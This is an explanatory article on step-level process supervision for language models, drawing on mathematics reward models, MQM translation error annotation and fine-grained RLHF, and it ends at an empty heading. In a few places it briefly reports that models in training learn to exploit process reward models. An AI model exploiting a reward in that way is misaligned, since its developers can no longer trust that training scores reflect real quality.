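# Step-level supervision for open-ended AI tasks, and what translation error marking can teach it

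## Step-level supervision and the missing answer key

Process supervision trains AI models on judgements of the individual steps that lead to an answer, while outcome supervision uses only a judgement of the finished answer. Researchers have developed process supervision mostly on mathematics problems, where a step is typically a line of working and someone already knows the final answer. Much of the work that people give to language models, such as giving advice, writing reports and translating, is open-ended, with many acceptable answers and no answer key.

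Professional translation assessment has long dealt with the lack of an answer key. Trained annotators read a translation, mark each faulty passage, name the kind of error and grade its severity. Whether AI developers could supervise other open-ended work in the same way depends partly on how much process supervision in mathematics relies on the answer key.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

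A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model answers a question, some procedure gives the answer a score, called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used algorithm, which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to an algebra problem and two are right. If a right solution earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two right solutions more likely and the other six less likely.

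For mathematics, a program can calculate the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one, and for code, it can run tests. Where no such check exists, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as a function that equals 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, in which each term scores one step given the question and the steps so far. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a checker exists, but they carry little information. A wrong twenty-line solution earns a single 0, which doesn't show which line went wrong. Researchers call the difficulty of tracing a result back to its causes the credit assignment problem. Process rewards ease this problem, but step scores are harder to collect, and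 a model in training can exploit badly specified ones more easily.

A process reward model is trained to score each step of another model's work. It can supply rewards during training, and it can also choose among many candidate solutions from the other model by picking the one with the best steps.

### The PRM800K experiment

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision. On grade-school word problems, it found little difference in final answers. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong, and one trained only on whether its answers were correct got 23.5% wrong. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions that ended in the right answer, 12.4% contained at least one faulty step when the model was trained on final answers alone, compared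 with 3.8% when it was trained with step-level feedback.

The following year a team at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions, one step per line, to problems from MATH, a standard collection of difficult mathematics problems. Human labellers then judged the steps. To join the main phase, a labeller had to match the researchers' verdicts at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

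Labellers gave each step one of three labels. A positive step was correct, reasonable in context and moved the solution forward. A neutral step was correct and reasonable but made no progress. Everything else was negative. For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The team mainly showed them solutions that its current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each of those had to contain a mistake the model had missed. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

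The process reward model trained on these labels assigns each step a probability of being correct and multiplies the probabilities, so three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a solution score of about 0.41. The team generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 held-out problems, and the highest-scoring solution had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the candidates, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of candidates rose. On more than 200 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 candidates for each, the process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote.

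The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers and every small model trained on the same solutions. Process supervision did better there too. They attributed the advantage to credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking a solution wrong gives a reward model little information compared with marking where it went wrong. They tested the reward models only at selecting solutions and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. They also left open whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

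### Process reward models in 2026

Researchers have since applied the method to programming, translation, medicine, finance, robotics and agents, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as clicks on a website, have made the subject more urgent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end gives each step a sparser and noisier signal as the task lengthens.

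Specially trained process reward models have nonetheless had a mixed record. DeepSeek tried them for its reasoning model and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons: a step is hard to define in general reasoning, its correctness is hard to judge, and the model in training learns to exploit the reward model. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that trained process reward models also do worse than suitably prompted ordinary language models on problems that differ from the reward models' training data. That work still uses step scores to train agents, but takes them from a general-purpose model with no extra training.

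### How step labels depend on the answer

The human labellers in both early experiments could see the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues' labellers saw a reference solution beside the model's attempt and marked the first "major mistake", defined as a step that states something incorrect or one after which nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. The PRM800K labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. The answer sometimes helped labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. The researchers also used it to choose which solutions to show them, since they selected convincing wrong solutions and needed a way to tell that these were wrong.

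Labelling only as far as the first mistake is a common convention in mathematics. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that labels become ambiguous after an error, because it is unclear whether to call a later line correct if it is a valid deduction from a false premise.

Automatic labelling depends even more on the known answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer and estimates that potential by sampling. A program cuts the solution off after the step, has a language model finish it several times and compares each final answer with the known one. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise.

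One problem in PRM800K asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. Suppose a model writes the four steps below, and a program samples eight continuations after each. The counts are invented for illustration.

| Step | Continuations that end in 14 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
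| 2. Then x / (3x − 7) = 2/5. | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 6x − 7. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4. So x = 7. | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 3 contains the mistake, because 2 times 7 is 14. Seven continuations carry the error forward, but in one the model goes back to step 2, multiplies again and gets 14. The soft label drops sharply at step 3, while the hard label counts step 3 as correct and places the error one step too late.

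Sampling from every step takes a lot of computation. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced it with a binary search in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. Their program samples continuations from the middle of a solution. If any of them ends correctly, the first error should lie in the second half; otherwise, it probably lies in the first. The program repeats this on the suspect half until it isolates one step. The team collected more than 1.5 million labels this way without human annotators.

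Such labels are noisy but still useful. When Wang and colleagues used theirs as rewards, a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for training with an outcome reward model. The noise matters more when the aim is to find mistakes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on three kinds of labels and tested how well each model located the first error. The score, out of 100, combines success on faulty solutions with success on faultless ones. Models trained on human labels scored 56.5, those trained on labels from a language model acting as judge scored 46.5, and those trained on labels from counted continuations scored 40.1, although the human set was less than a third the size of the other two. When the same models had to pick the best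 of eight solutions by final answer, the order reversed, with 65.9% for counted continuations and 64.9% for human labels. Labels made from final answers seem to teach a model to predict final answers, which is a different skill from finding errors in the steps.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes the noise to a conflict of definitions, because correctness is a property of the step itself, while a count of continuations measures what a particular model is likely to do next. This is a fair argument against treating the answer key as the only basis for judging a step. A competent reader can see that step 3 is wrong without knowing that the answer is 14, by checking it against the rules of algebra. Step labels in mathematics therefore have two independent bases, a known final answer and agreed rules for each step.

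### A letter of advice

Suppose a woman asks a language model whether her frail father should move into her small flat, even though her husband objects. The model writes a ten-sentence letter, and the fourth sentence proposes a three-month trial stay. Is that sentence a good step?

An annotator following the instructions from the word-problem experiment would have to ask whether the correct solution is still within reach. But a letter has no correct solution, and nearly any letter can still turn out well, because a later sentence can qualify or withdraw an earlier one. Stopping at the first mistake also makes little sense, because a tactless second sentence does not invalidate sound advice in the sixth.

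The sampling method fails sooner. Eight continuations from the fourth sentence produce eight different letters, some favouring the trial stay and others leaning towards a nearby care home. The program has no correct answer to compare them with, so it cannot count how many end correctly. A developer could have another model grade each finished letter and average the grades, but the result would depend on the grader's opinion of whole letters, and any bias in the grader would pass into every step label. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that using a language model to check answers against a known solution works well for short, well-defined answers but extends poorly to open-ended writing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which derives process-level rewards by comparing a model's critiques with human ones, also warns that its method may not transfer to fully open-ended tasks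 without ground truth.

A letter can also fail without containing a bad sentence, for instance if it never mentions the husband. Agents can fail in a similar way. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learn to locate the first faulty step although their reward depends only on the final verdict. The method improved results on agent tasks by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, a smaller and less consistent gain than in mathematics. The proposed explanation is that an agent may fail because an action is missing or the evidence is thin, with no single invalid step to find.

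A careful reader can spot some faults in the letter without an answer key, such as a misstated pension rule or a contradiction, and underline the passage. Translation annotators do much the same under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking and grading errors. But without a key, the label is only as good as the reader's judgement, and the usual first test of that judgement is whether a second reader agrees.

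### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement, the degree to which different annotators give the same judgements on the same text, is imperfect even when they have a reference solution. Uesato and colleagues had two people check the solutions used for evaluation. Their best model's average rate of faulty reasoning was 3.4%, but the rate is 0% if a solution counts as faulty only when both people find an error, and 6.8% if one person is enough.

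Raw agreement can flatter annotators, because people who mark few errors will agree on most sentences by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators who sort the same items into categories, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random at their own overall rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose each annotator marks two of the letter's ten sentences as faulty, and only one sentence is marked by both. They agree on that sentence and on the seven that neither marked, so pₒ is 0.8. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

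Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing judgements. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, which suits severity grades because minor and critical are further apart than minor and major.

Span F1 measures how closely the words two annotators underlined match, which neither of the previous measures does when applied to whole sentences. It takes one annotator's error spans as the reference and combines precision, the share of the other annotator's marked text that lies inside the reference, with recall, the share of the reference that the other annotator also marked. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Suppose the letter says "You should simply tell your husband that the matter is settled." One annotator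 marks "simply tell your husband", four words, and the other marks "tell your husband that the matter is settled", eight words. They share three words. With the first annotator as reference, precision is 3/8, recall is 3/4 and span F1 is 0.5. A rule that accepts only identical spans would give the same pair 0, so span F1 scores are comparable only when they use the same matching rule.

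## How professional translators mark, grade and score errors

### Quality relative to a specification

MQM grew out of QTLaunchPad and QT21, two research projects the European Union funded between 2012 and 2018. Error checklists for translation already existed. The LISA QA Model, from the 1990s, covered software and its documentation, and SAE J2450 (2001) covered car service manuals, but companies used both well outside those fields. Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit, in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, objected that such models treated a translation as right or wrong against an ideal standard, whatever the text was for.

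They proposed judging a translation against its specification, which is what the client and the translator have agreed the job requires. A good translation is as accurate and fluent as its audience and purpose demand, and it meets any other agreed terms. The same fault can therefore count as an error in one job and not in another. Subtitles have to be short, so an annotator would mark missing words only if viewers could no longer follow the film. A metric for service manuals might leave out style, while one for advertising would give it high priority. QTLaunchPad's *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013) gives the example of a text about Hungarian culture which explains that Hungarians put the family name first. A translator working into Hungarian should omit the explanation, because any educated reader already knows this.

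To cover so many kinds of job, the project team compared more than twenty existing quality measures and merged their error types into one catalogue, which had 108 entries by November 2013. Users aren't meant to apply them all, and Lommel and his co-workers expected most to pick a dozen or fewer that suit the specification. MQM is therefore more a vocabulary for building metrics than a single metric. A community group at the W3C, the body that develops web standards, now maintains it, and W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* lists updating it for generative AI among the group's aims. *CHORUS* (2026), which describes a system for translators working with AI agents, adopts MQM partly because professionals, researchers and quality controllers already use it widely.

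### Marking a segment

The most influential version of MQM in machine translation research comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google, 2021), which adapts the scheme to news translation and includes the instructions given to annotators.

Annotators see a whole document divided into segments of one or more sentences, with the source text next to the translation. They work through it in reading order and can go back to change earlier marks. When they are unsure whether a phrase is an error, they judge it by how well it fits the document rather than how it reads in isolation.

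The annotator highlights each error as narrowly as possible. Two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors, but if the same stretch of text contains several errors, the annotator records only the most severe. An omission leaves nothing to highlight in the translation, so the annotator highlights the missing content in the source. This is possible because the source determines what the translation should contain, whereas the letter about the frail father has no source text to compare it with.

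The annotator then chooses a category. The examples below come mostly from QTLaunchPad, sorted into the categories that Freitag and colleagues used.

| Category | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mistranslation | The source warns against doses greater than 200 mg, the translation against doses less than 200 mg. |
| Accuracy | Omission | A paragraph of the source is missing. |
| Accuracy | Addition | The translation contains stray text from another job. |
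| Accuracy | Untranslated text | One sentence of an English translation is still in Japanese. |
| Fluency | Grammar | "They was expecting a report." |
| Fluency | Spelling | The German word *Zustellung* appears as *Zustetlugn*. |
| Fluency | Punctuation | A semicolon stands where a comma should be. |
| Fluency | Register | A German legal notice uses the informal *du* for "you" instead of *Sie*. |
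| Fluency | Inconsistency | Readers should send bug reports to a mailing list on one page and to an online tracker on another. |
| Terminology | Inappropriate for context | "Dog", a technical term in musicology, becomes *Hund*, the animal, instead of *Schnarre*. |
| Style | Awkward | Long, confusing sentences are hard to understand. |
| Locale convention | Date format | An American text has 2012-06-07 instead of 06/07/2012. |

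Annotators can also choose "other", "source error" or "non-translation". A source error is a fault in the original text and does not count against the translation. Annotators use "non-translation" when a segment is too garbled to pick out separate errors.

Accuracy is how well a translation matches its source, and fluency is its quality as a piece of writing. Under the QTLaunchPad rules, an error that a reader could detect only by comparing the two texts cannot be a fluency error. For example, if a German source gives a date as 09.02.09, meaning 9 February, and the English translation has September 2, this is an accuracy error because the English is well formed but the date is wrong.

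In practice, annotators don't always keep error categories distinct. Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues (2014), in *Using a New Analytic Measure for the Annotation and Analysis*, published the first results from annotating machine translations with MQM. Their annotators seemed to separate terminology errors from mistranslations largely by the length of the marked text, which averaged 1.42 words for terminology and 2.13 for mistranslation. Whether the marked words were technical terms made no systematic difference. The team merged the two categories and wrote a decision tree to guide later annotators.

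Broad categories can also be a problem, because they group very different errors together. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) applied MQM to translations between English and several Arabic dialects, and annotators labelled 60% of the errors they marked as mistranslations. These included output in the wrong dialect, mishandled honorifics and mistranslated proverbs. A developer who learns only that most errors are mistranslations has little idea what to fix, so the team designed new categories based on levels of language, from social context down to spelling.

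Finally, the annotator grades the error's severity. Freitag and colleagues call an error major if it may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in a prominent part of the text. Readers would notice a minor error but would not be misled by it. Annotators use neutral for remarks that carry no penalty, such as a preference for another wording. Severity is independent of category, so even a missing comma can be a major error if it changes the meaning significantly.

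### From marks to a score

To compare translation systems, Freitag and colleagues converted the marks into penalty points.

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

The researchers add up the points for each segment and average the totals over its annotators. A score of zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse. Annotators mark at most the five most severe errors in a segment, which limits the effect of long segments. The worst possible score is therefore 25, which an annotator gives for five or more major errors or for a single non-translation. Minor punctuation errors count for little because they rarely affect meaning and a program can easily correct them.

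Suppose a German medicine leaflet has the sentence "Bitte nehmen Sie höchstens zwei Tabletten am Tag und trinken Sie dazu vor dem Schlafengehen ein Glas Wasser." It means that patients should take at most two tablets a day, with a glass of water before bed. A machine produces "Please take at least two tablets a day , and drink thereto a glass of water before you go to bed." An annotator might mark three errors:

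- "at least" is a mistranslation and a major error, for 5 points.
- "thereto" is awkward style and a minor error, for 1 point.
- The space before the comma is a minor punctuation error, for 0.1 points.

The segment scores 6.1.

Freitag and colleagues chose the five-to-one ratio between major and minor errors by experiment. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and checked how stable the resulting ranking of translation systems was when they repeated the calculation on many random samples drawn from the same data. If the systems come out in much the same order every time, the ranking doesn't depend on which segments were in the test. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems.

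The experiment found a useful weight for ranking whole systems, but it did not measure how much worse a major error is for a reader. That difference becomes important if a developer uses the weights as training rewards. Even for ranking, the exact weight may matter little. When the team scored systems on their major errors alone, only two adjacent systems swapped places in each of the two language pairs.

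Other versions of MQM use different weights, and most add a critical grade above major.

| Version | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula, with weights from the LISA QA Model | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| MQM standard as Freitag's team found it | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | not used |
| MQM 2.0 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

In their original paper on the framework, Lommel and colleagues admitted they did not know whether their weights were valid in general. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) later supported those weights for translations of user-generated content. It compared several sets of weights using two random samples of 5,000 and found the ranking most stable with 1, 5 and 10.

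Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical grade because its meaning depends on the text's purpose, and they expected the line between major and critical errors to be highly subjective. The body that develops MQM kept the grade. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) present the scoring rules for MQM 2.0 in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*. They define a critical error as one that makes the entire content unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. They want the weights to rise exponentially with severity because the risk does too.

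A plain sum also grows with the length of the text. If the leaflet sentence appeared twice in one segment with the same errors, the score would double to 12.2, although the translation would be no worse. Some schemes therefore divide the penalty by the number of words. Geng, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Unify word-level and span-level tasks*, use the formula

score = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) / number of words

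where 1 is perfect. The leaflet sentence has 20 words, one major error and two minor ones, since this formula gives no discount for punctuation. It scores 1 − 7/20, or 0.65.

An annotator with a critical grade available would probably use it here, because a patient who takes too many tablets could be seriously harmed. The score then drops to 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. Magdy and colleagues weight a critical error at 25, which would make it 1 − 27/20, or −0.35, but their formula replaces negative scores with 0, so the same sentence would get the lowest possible score.

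Translation companies usually need to pass or fail a whole job. MQM 2.0 divides the penalty points by the length of the sample in words and multiplies by 1,000, and the client sets a limit in advance. In examples from Lommel and colleagues, a legal client accepts 5 points per thousand words and a client with a technical help forum accepts 28. If the leaflet is 1,000 words long and has no other errors, its 7 points exceed the legal client's limit but not the forum client's. Grading the dosage error as critical brings the total to 27, which is still within the forum client's limit. Because a points limit can let through one dangerous mistake in an otherwise clean text, many quality systems fail any translation with a critical error. Clients can also weight error categories, for instance by penalising accuracy errors more heavily in a contract and style errors more heavily in an advertisement.

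Even dividing error counts by length doesn't match how people judge long texts. A large buyer of translations told the MQM 2.0 team that evaluators would fail a single page for one major mistranslation, and seven pages for only three or four. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have seen several errors become more alert to further ones. They propose a curved scale that tolerates fewer errors per page as the sample grows, and they warn that scores for single segments are too uncertain to rely on.

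### Professionals against crowd workers

Much human evaluation of machine translation once relied on crowd workers or researchers, who gave each segment an overall score. Freitag and colleagues tested whether this method ranked systems correctly. They took translations of 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual conference where research groups enter translation systems in a common test. For each language pair, they compared ten sets of translations, including three by humans for German and two for English.

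Three new groups rated the material. Crowd workers and six professional translators per language pair scored segments from 0 to 6, while another six professionals per language pair annotated errors under MQM. Every segment received three ratings from each professional group and one from the crowd. The professionals did not know which system had produced a translation, and each rated all ten versions of the documents they received. The study compared the results with the original WMT scores, which came from crowd workers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German.

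The table gives the ranks of the three human translations into German and of the two highest-ranked machine systems from the original evaluation.

| Translation | Original WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

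Human P is a deliberately free translation, which linguists made by paraphrasing an existing one as much as possible. It came last in the original evaluation, but both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers tend to favour literal translations, which are easier to check. Under MQM, annotators can lower the score only by marking an error, which helps to protect a translation that is merely unusual.

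The change was larger for Chinese to English. The original evaluation rated only one of the two human translations and ranked it ninth, while the MQM annotators ranked it second, behind the other human translation. The two human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62 penalty points per segment, compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation system. Across all systems, the original and MQM rankings were negatively correlated. These figures describe machine translation in 2020, but the lesson about evaluators applies however good the systems are.

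The results suggest that a reader's competence matters more for ranking systems than whether they mark errors. Professionals who gave only scores from 0 to 6 ranked the systems almost as the MQM annotators did, and they too put all the human translations first, while crowd workers using the same scale did not. The professionals' advantage may be partly due to rating each segment three times. Freitag and colleagues considered the simple scale sufficient for a contest like WMT, provided that professionals use it.

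MQM showed wider gaps between human and machine translations, and the paper recommends it for comparing systems that are close in quality, such as two versions of the same one. The two professional methods agreed much less on individual segments than on whole systems, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 on segments. Rewarding or correcting a particular answer requires judgements at that level, so a method that ranks systems well may not be good enough for training.

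### Error Span Annotation

Trained MQM annotators are expensive and, for many languages, unavailable. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESA, a cheaper method that bilingual speakers and ordinary translators can use.

The annotator marks every faulty span and grades it minor or major, but does not choose a category. For an omission, they mark the word "missing", which is displayed after the translation. They then use a slider to score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The scale's four reference points are 0 (no meaning preserved), 33 (some meaning preserved), 66 (most meaning preserved, with few grammar mistakes) and 100 (perfect meaning and grammar).

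Dropping the categories saves time and makes training in the MQM typology unnecessary, but developers no longer learn which kinds of error a system makes. Kocmi and colleagues accept this because they designed ESA for evaluation rather than diagnosis, and because someone can still classify the marked errors afterwards.

The overall score addresses weaknesses in the penalty sum, including its dependence on length. Another weakness is that one mistake can produce two marks. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with a verb for entering data. The correct verb needs a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two words for one wrong choice. A sum would penalize both, but the annotator could take the connection into account and gave the sentence 70. The overall score can also reflect weaknesses that can't be tied to particular words. In the ESA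 tutorial, annotators are instructed to mark nothing in a stilted but correct translation and still give it about 70.

Annotators give the score last so that their marks remind them of what they have found. To test the method, Kocmi and colleagues had annotators rate English-to-German translations by thirteen translators, twelve machine systems and one human. They used the original MQM annotations from WMT 2023 as the standard and counted how many of the 78 pairs of translators each method ranked in the same order. ESA and a fresh round of MQM annotation both matched the standard on 94.9% of pairs. Penalty sums from the ESA marks alone matched it on fewer pairs. The typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM.

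Each ESA annotator both marks errors and gives a score, so the weight of 5 for a major error can also be checked without ranking translation systems. Kocmi and colleagues varied that weight and found that the penalty sum correlated best with the annotators' own scores when it was 4.8. This is good evidence that five to one roughly matches how people weigh major against minor translation errors, although the study covered only one language pair and the annotators could see their marks when they chose a score.

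The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked the planted error 76% of the time, and ESA annotators 56%. Yet the ESA score was lower for the damaged version than for the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM. Some ESA annotators evidently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking the error. The missing marks do little harm when the aim is to rank systems, but a model trained only on the marks would treat the unmarked errors as correct.

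## The case for training on marked errors

A reader who gives a translation 70 out of 100 has usually noticed something wrong and could point to it, but the score doesn't record it. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, describe two translations that both score 70, one with several scattered minor errors and the other with major errors that could hinder understanding. A model trained only on the scores would get the same signal from both.

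The case for training on marked errors starts from the idea that an overall judgement largely summarises the faults a reader noticed. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* that a reader has to find a false claim before labelling an answer as containing one. Since the reader has already found the fault, a developer may as well record its location and use that in training.

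Ordinary reinforcement learning gets no information about where an error is. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the only reward is for the finished answer, the algorithm that compares each answer with its group's average gives every token in an answer the same credit. In the earlier example of eight algebra solutions, two of them right, each token of a right solution gets 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, even if it is filler. Each token of a wrong solution gets −0.25, including those in the correct lines before the mistake. This noise tends to average out over many samples, but those samples require computation. The problem grows when an answer receives several rewards at once, because credit from the other rewards can outweigh the penalty for an error, as *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) explains.

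Marking errors also adds little work if the reader has to look for them anyway. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared pairs of long answers. The annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose the better answer, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked passages they liked or disliked. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) report about six minutes per question for either kind of feedback, but in that time their annotators either marked errors in one answer or compared four answers.

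### Separate rewards for separate faults

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a reward model trained on people's choices between whole answers. Wu and colleagues' method, Fine-Grained RLHF, replaces it with several reward models, each of which detects one type of fault and scores text in segments of a length suited to that fault.

In their main experiment, they gave a model ambiguous factual questions with relevant passages, and it had to answer each question in a paragraph. They first trained T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, on 1,000 human-written answers. Crowd workers then marked errors in the model's own answers to about 2,800 more questions. Because workers often disagreed on exactly where an error began and ended, the researchers trained the reward models to judge fixed units of text.

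| Fault | Unit | Output of the reward model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score learned from comparing answers | 0.3 |

Missing information has no location in the answer, so even this method judges completeness on the whole text.

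Wu and colleagues illustrate the rewards with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence says it takes longer, which is relevant but false, so it gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second, which gives the lower boiling point as the reason, is relevant and true, so it gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The whole answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. Ordinary RLHF gives the same answer a single reward of −0.35 at the end, which doesn't show that only the first sentence is wrong.

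The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network to estimate how much reward will follow from each point in the answer. PPO makes a token more likely if the rewards are higher than the estimate, and less likely if they are lower. A penalty on each token also discourages the model from drifting far from its original way of writing.

On 200 test questions, human evaluators found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text in answers from Fine-Grained RLHF than in those from ordinary RLHF. They judged the Fine-Grained RLHF answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. For overall quality, they preferred Fine-Grained RLHF in 30.5% of cases and ordinary RLHF in 24.5%. The lead is modest, but the ordinary RLHF model had been trained directly on preferences about overall quality.

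Part of the lead may come from the weakness of the preference reward model. It agreed with human choices only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model predicted which answer left out less with 70.9% accuracy. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that judging overall quality is a vaguer task than judging a specific fault. That supports their approach, but it also means the rewards in the experiment differed in accuracy as well as in whether they were local or overall.

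A simpler experiment isolates the effect of identifying which sentence is at fault. The model had to continue texts that tend to provoke toxic output, and both versions of training used the same automatic toxicity detector. One version scored only the finished text. The other scored the text after every sentence and rewarded each sentence according to how much it raised or lowered the toxicity. Average worst-case toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text.

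### When the rewards compete

Wu and colleagues found that their three reward models conflicted with each other. Early in training, the relevance reward rose quickly while the completeness reward fell, and then both trends reversed. An answer can avoid irrelevance by saying little, but then it omits information.

The researchers could use this conflict to control the model's style. When they raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became nearly a third shorter and less factual, because the model drew less on the passages. Removing a reward had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages and its answers grew by about three quarters. Without the factual reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up.

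Marking errors therefore still requires an overall judgement. Someone has to decide how much a missing fact matters compared with an irrelevant one, and in this method they do so by setting the weights. Annotators who give a holistic preference make the same trade-off without stating it.

The conflict persists in recent work. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that strict penalties for unsupported claims made long answers better grounded but taught models to cover less. The best balance in their experiments came from combining a grounding reward with rewards for relevance and for covering a list of key points, so the training also used criteria written for each question.

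*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate instead of a weighted sum, so that good writing can't make up for a false claim. Its reward model was trained on answers in which people had marked hallucinations, meaning passages the source material doesn't support. If the model flags nothing, the answer gets 1 plus a reward for good writing. If it flags anything, the answer gets no writing reward and a penalty equal to the flagged share of its text, so an answer with a tenth flagged gets −0.1.

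On a question-answering test, the trained model's hallucination rate fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, and its creative-writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. But the reward model used in training also measured the hallucinations, so some of that improvement may reflect hallucinations it failed to detect. Compared with a simple weighted sum, the gate reduced hallucinations in summaries but slightly increased them in question answering, and it lowered the creative-writing score. Yu and colleagues also give the whole answer one reward. They use the marks to calculate that reward better, but it doesn't show the model in training which passage caused the penalty.

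### Making a marked span less likely

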